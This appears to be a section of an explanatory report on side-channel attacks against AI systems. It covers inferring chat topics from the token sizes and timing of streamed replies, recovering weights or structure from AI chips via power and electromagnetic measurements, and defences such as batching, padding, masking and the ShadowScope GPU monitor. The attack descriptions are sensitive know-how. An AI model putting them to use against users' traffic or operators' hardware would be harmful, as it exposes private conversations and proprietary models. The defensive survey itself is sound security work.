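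Batching worked much better on most other models, and it adds little delay. At 50 tokens per second, a batch of five fills in a tenth of a second, which few readers would notice. But batching alone isn't reliable. Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and the classifiers still scored 99% on them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent nearly 18 at a time and still leaked some information, with the classifiers scoring 84%.

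An observer with many packets can average out the randomness in random padding. A service could instead pad every message to the same size, so that an observer could learn nothing about individual tokens from the message sizes. McDonald and Bar Or put the average token at 4.5 characters, so padding each one to 32 bytes would add about 14 KB to a 500-token reply, less than a small picture on a web page. The service could split the rare longer token across two messages.

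To hide the timing as well, the service would have to send these messages at a fixed rate, a little slower than the model's usual pace, and send dummy messages whenever no token was ready. With one message every 25 milliseconds instead of every 21, the 500-token reply takes 12.5 seconds instead of 10.4. The observer could still count the messages, so the service would also need to add dummy messages at the end of the reply to hide its length. McDonald and Bar Or prefer packet injection because it doesn't delay the text.

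### Who adopted which defence

Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, introduced random padding in March 2024 in response to the attack by Weiss and colleagues. McDonald and Bar Or notified providers of the attack they had developed in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the vulnerability by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several had not replied by November 2025. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already batching tokens, probably to reduce the number of messages rather than for privacy.

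A provider may protect its website and its API differently. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites combined batching with padding, while the same companies' APIs only grouped a few tokens. They knew of no company except Cloudflare that claimed to pad its API traffic. This conflicts with McDonald and Bar Or, who cite a change to OpenAI's API software that adds padding. The two teams may have looked at different times.

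Padding by the provider also protects only the connection to the provider's customer. Suppose a clinic builds a chat website on top of a padded API. The clinic's server removes the padding and streams the text to patients one token at a time, so an observer near the patient sees the original token lengths. Zhang and colleagues built such a chatbot on a GPT model and identified the topic of medical questions 92% of the time, although the API sent tokens in groups. The company that runs the website has to add its own batching or padding, which the common web frameworks in the study didn't offer. If it doesn't need streaming, it can turn it off.

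### Power use and electromagnetic emissions

A person who can get close to the chip can measure the computation itself. A transistor uses most of its energy when it switches between 0 and 1. The chip therefore draws slightly more current when a register changes from 0101 to 1010, which switches all four bits, than when it changes from 0101 to 0110, which switches two. A changing current also produces a magnetic field, which a small coil near the chip can pick up.

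*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) distinguishes two ways to use power measurements. In simple power analysis, the attacker reads the recording directly. Each layer of a neural network produces its own pattern, so the recording can show where one layer ends and the next begins. In differential power analysis, the attacker records many runs with known inputs and guesses the value of a weight. For each guess, the attacker predicts how many bits should switch in each run and compares the predictions with the measurements. The guess that matches best is probably correct.

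The signal from one weight is tiny. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies on small devices in which the useful signal was less than a thousandth as strong as the noise. By a common rule of thumb, an attacker then needs roughly 28,000 recordings (28 / 0.001). A GPU makes the attack harder because it runs thousands of threads at once.

Researchers have recovered parts of models from real AI chips. BarraCUDA extracted the weights of an image-recognition network by measuring the electromagnetic emissions of small Nvidia GPUs made for devices such as robots and cameras. In 2024, TPUXtract, from North Carolina State University, recovered the structure of a network running on Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip. It identified details such as the type and size of each layer with a reported accuracy of 99.91%, but did not recover the weights. A thief who knows the structure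 can train a similar model with less trial and error.

Both attacks need a probe very close to the chip. The magnetic field of a small current loop falls with the cube of the distance, so at ten centimetres it is a million times weaker than at one millimetre. The owner of a smart camera can open it and measure for as long as they like. In a data centre, an attacker would have to get past the guards and a large heat sink, and the chip would be serving many users at once. A model's size also protects it, because recovering eight billion weights would take 93 days even at an assumed 1,000 weights per second.

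Some power attacks don't need a probe. Mohammadi and colleagues describe attacks on cloud FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits customers can configure. One customer's circuit can sense small voltage changes caused by another customer's work, and researchers have used this to steal the input data of neural networks. Mohammadi and colleagues also list an attack that used power consumption to infer the structure of models running on ordinary processors.

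Masking makes the measurements less useful. The chip splits each secret weight w into two random parts that add up to it, w = w₁ + w₂, and picks new parts for every run. For an input x, it computes w₁ · x and w₂ · x separately and adds the results. Each part is random, so the power used to process either one alone reveals nothing about w. An attacker has to combine measurements of both, which takes many more recordings.

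Masking makes the chip do at least twice as many multiplications, and steps that aren't simple sums and products require more computation. For a language model, memory is the bigger problem. Storing each weight as two parts doubles the memory needed, so the GPU has to read 280 GB instead of 140 GB for each token of the 70-billion-parameter model, and the minimum time per token doubles to 42 milliseconds. Writing new random parts takes further time. Masking also works best on whole numbers, while many models use floating-point numbers.

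A metal shield weakens the emissions without slowing the chip, but it adds weight and makes cooling harder, which matters for a GPU that gives off hundreds of watts. Someone can still measure the current in the power cable, or open the shield and put the probe inside. For a data centre, guarding the room is probably the better use of money. Makers of cameras and robots can't guard their products after selling them, so they have more reason to pay for masking, at least for the most valuable layers.

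### Side channels as a check on GPU programs

A program's recognisable trace can also help its owner notice when something has changed. ShadowScope applies this idea to GPUs. It uses performance counters, which count events such as instructions and memory reads, because power and electromagnetic signals are too noisy. The owner first records the counters while a trusted program runs. Later runs should produce a similar record, and ShadowScope raises an alarm if several samples in a row differ too much. Small marker routines before and after each real routine help line up the two recordings.

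Almusaddar and colleagues tested ShadowScope on a Tesla V100 and a GeForce RTX 4060. It detected 95% of attacks that skipped layers of a neural network, with false alarms in 2% of normal runs. It also detected practically all Rowhammer attacks, with 4% false alarms. It recognises Rowhammer's unusual pattern of memory accesses, so it can raise an alarm before any bit has flipped.

False alarms are a problem here too. At a rate of 4%, an operator with 1,000 normal runs a day would get about 40 of them. One test program with very short routines had a rate of 25%, because the counters can't take enough samples of such routines. Programs also need permission to read the counters, and operators often withhold it for security reasons.

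The researchers therefore propose a hardware version, ShadowScope+, that would take more frequent samples and compare them inside the GPU, without giving any program access to the counters. They estimate that it would slow programs by 4.6% on average. It requires a change to the chip, so only GPU makers could offer it.
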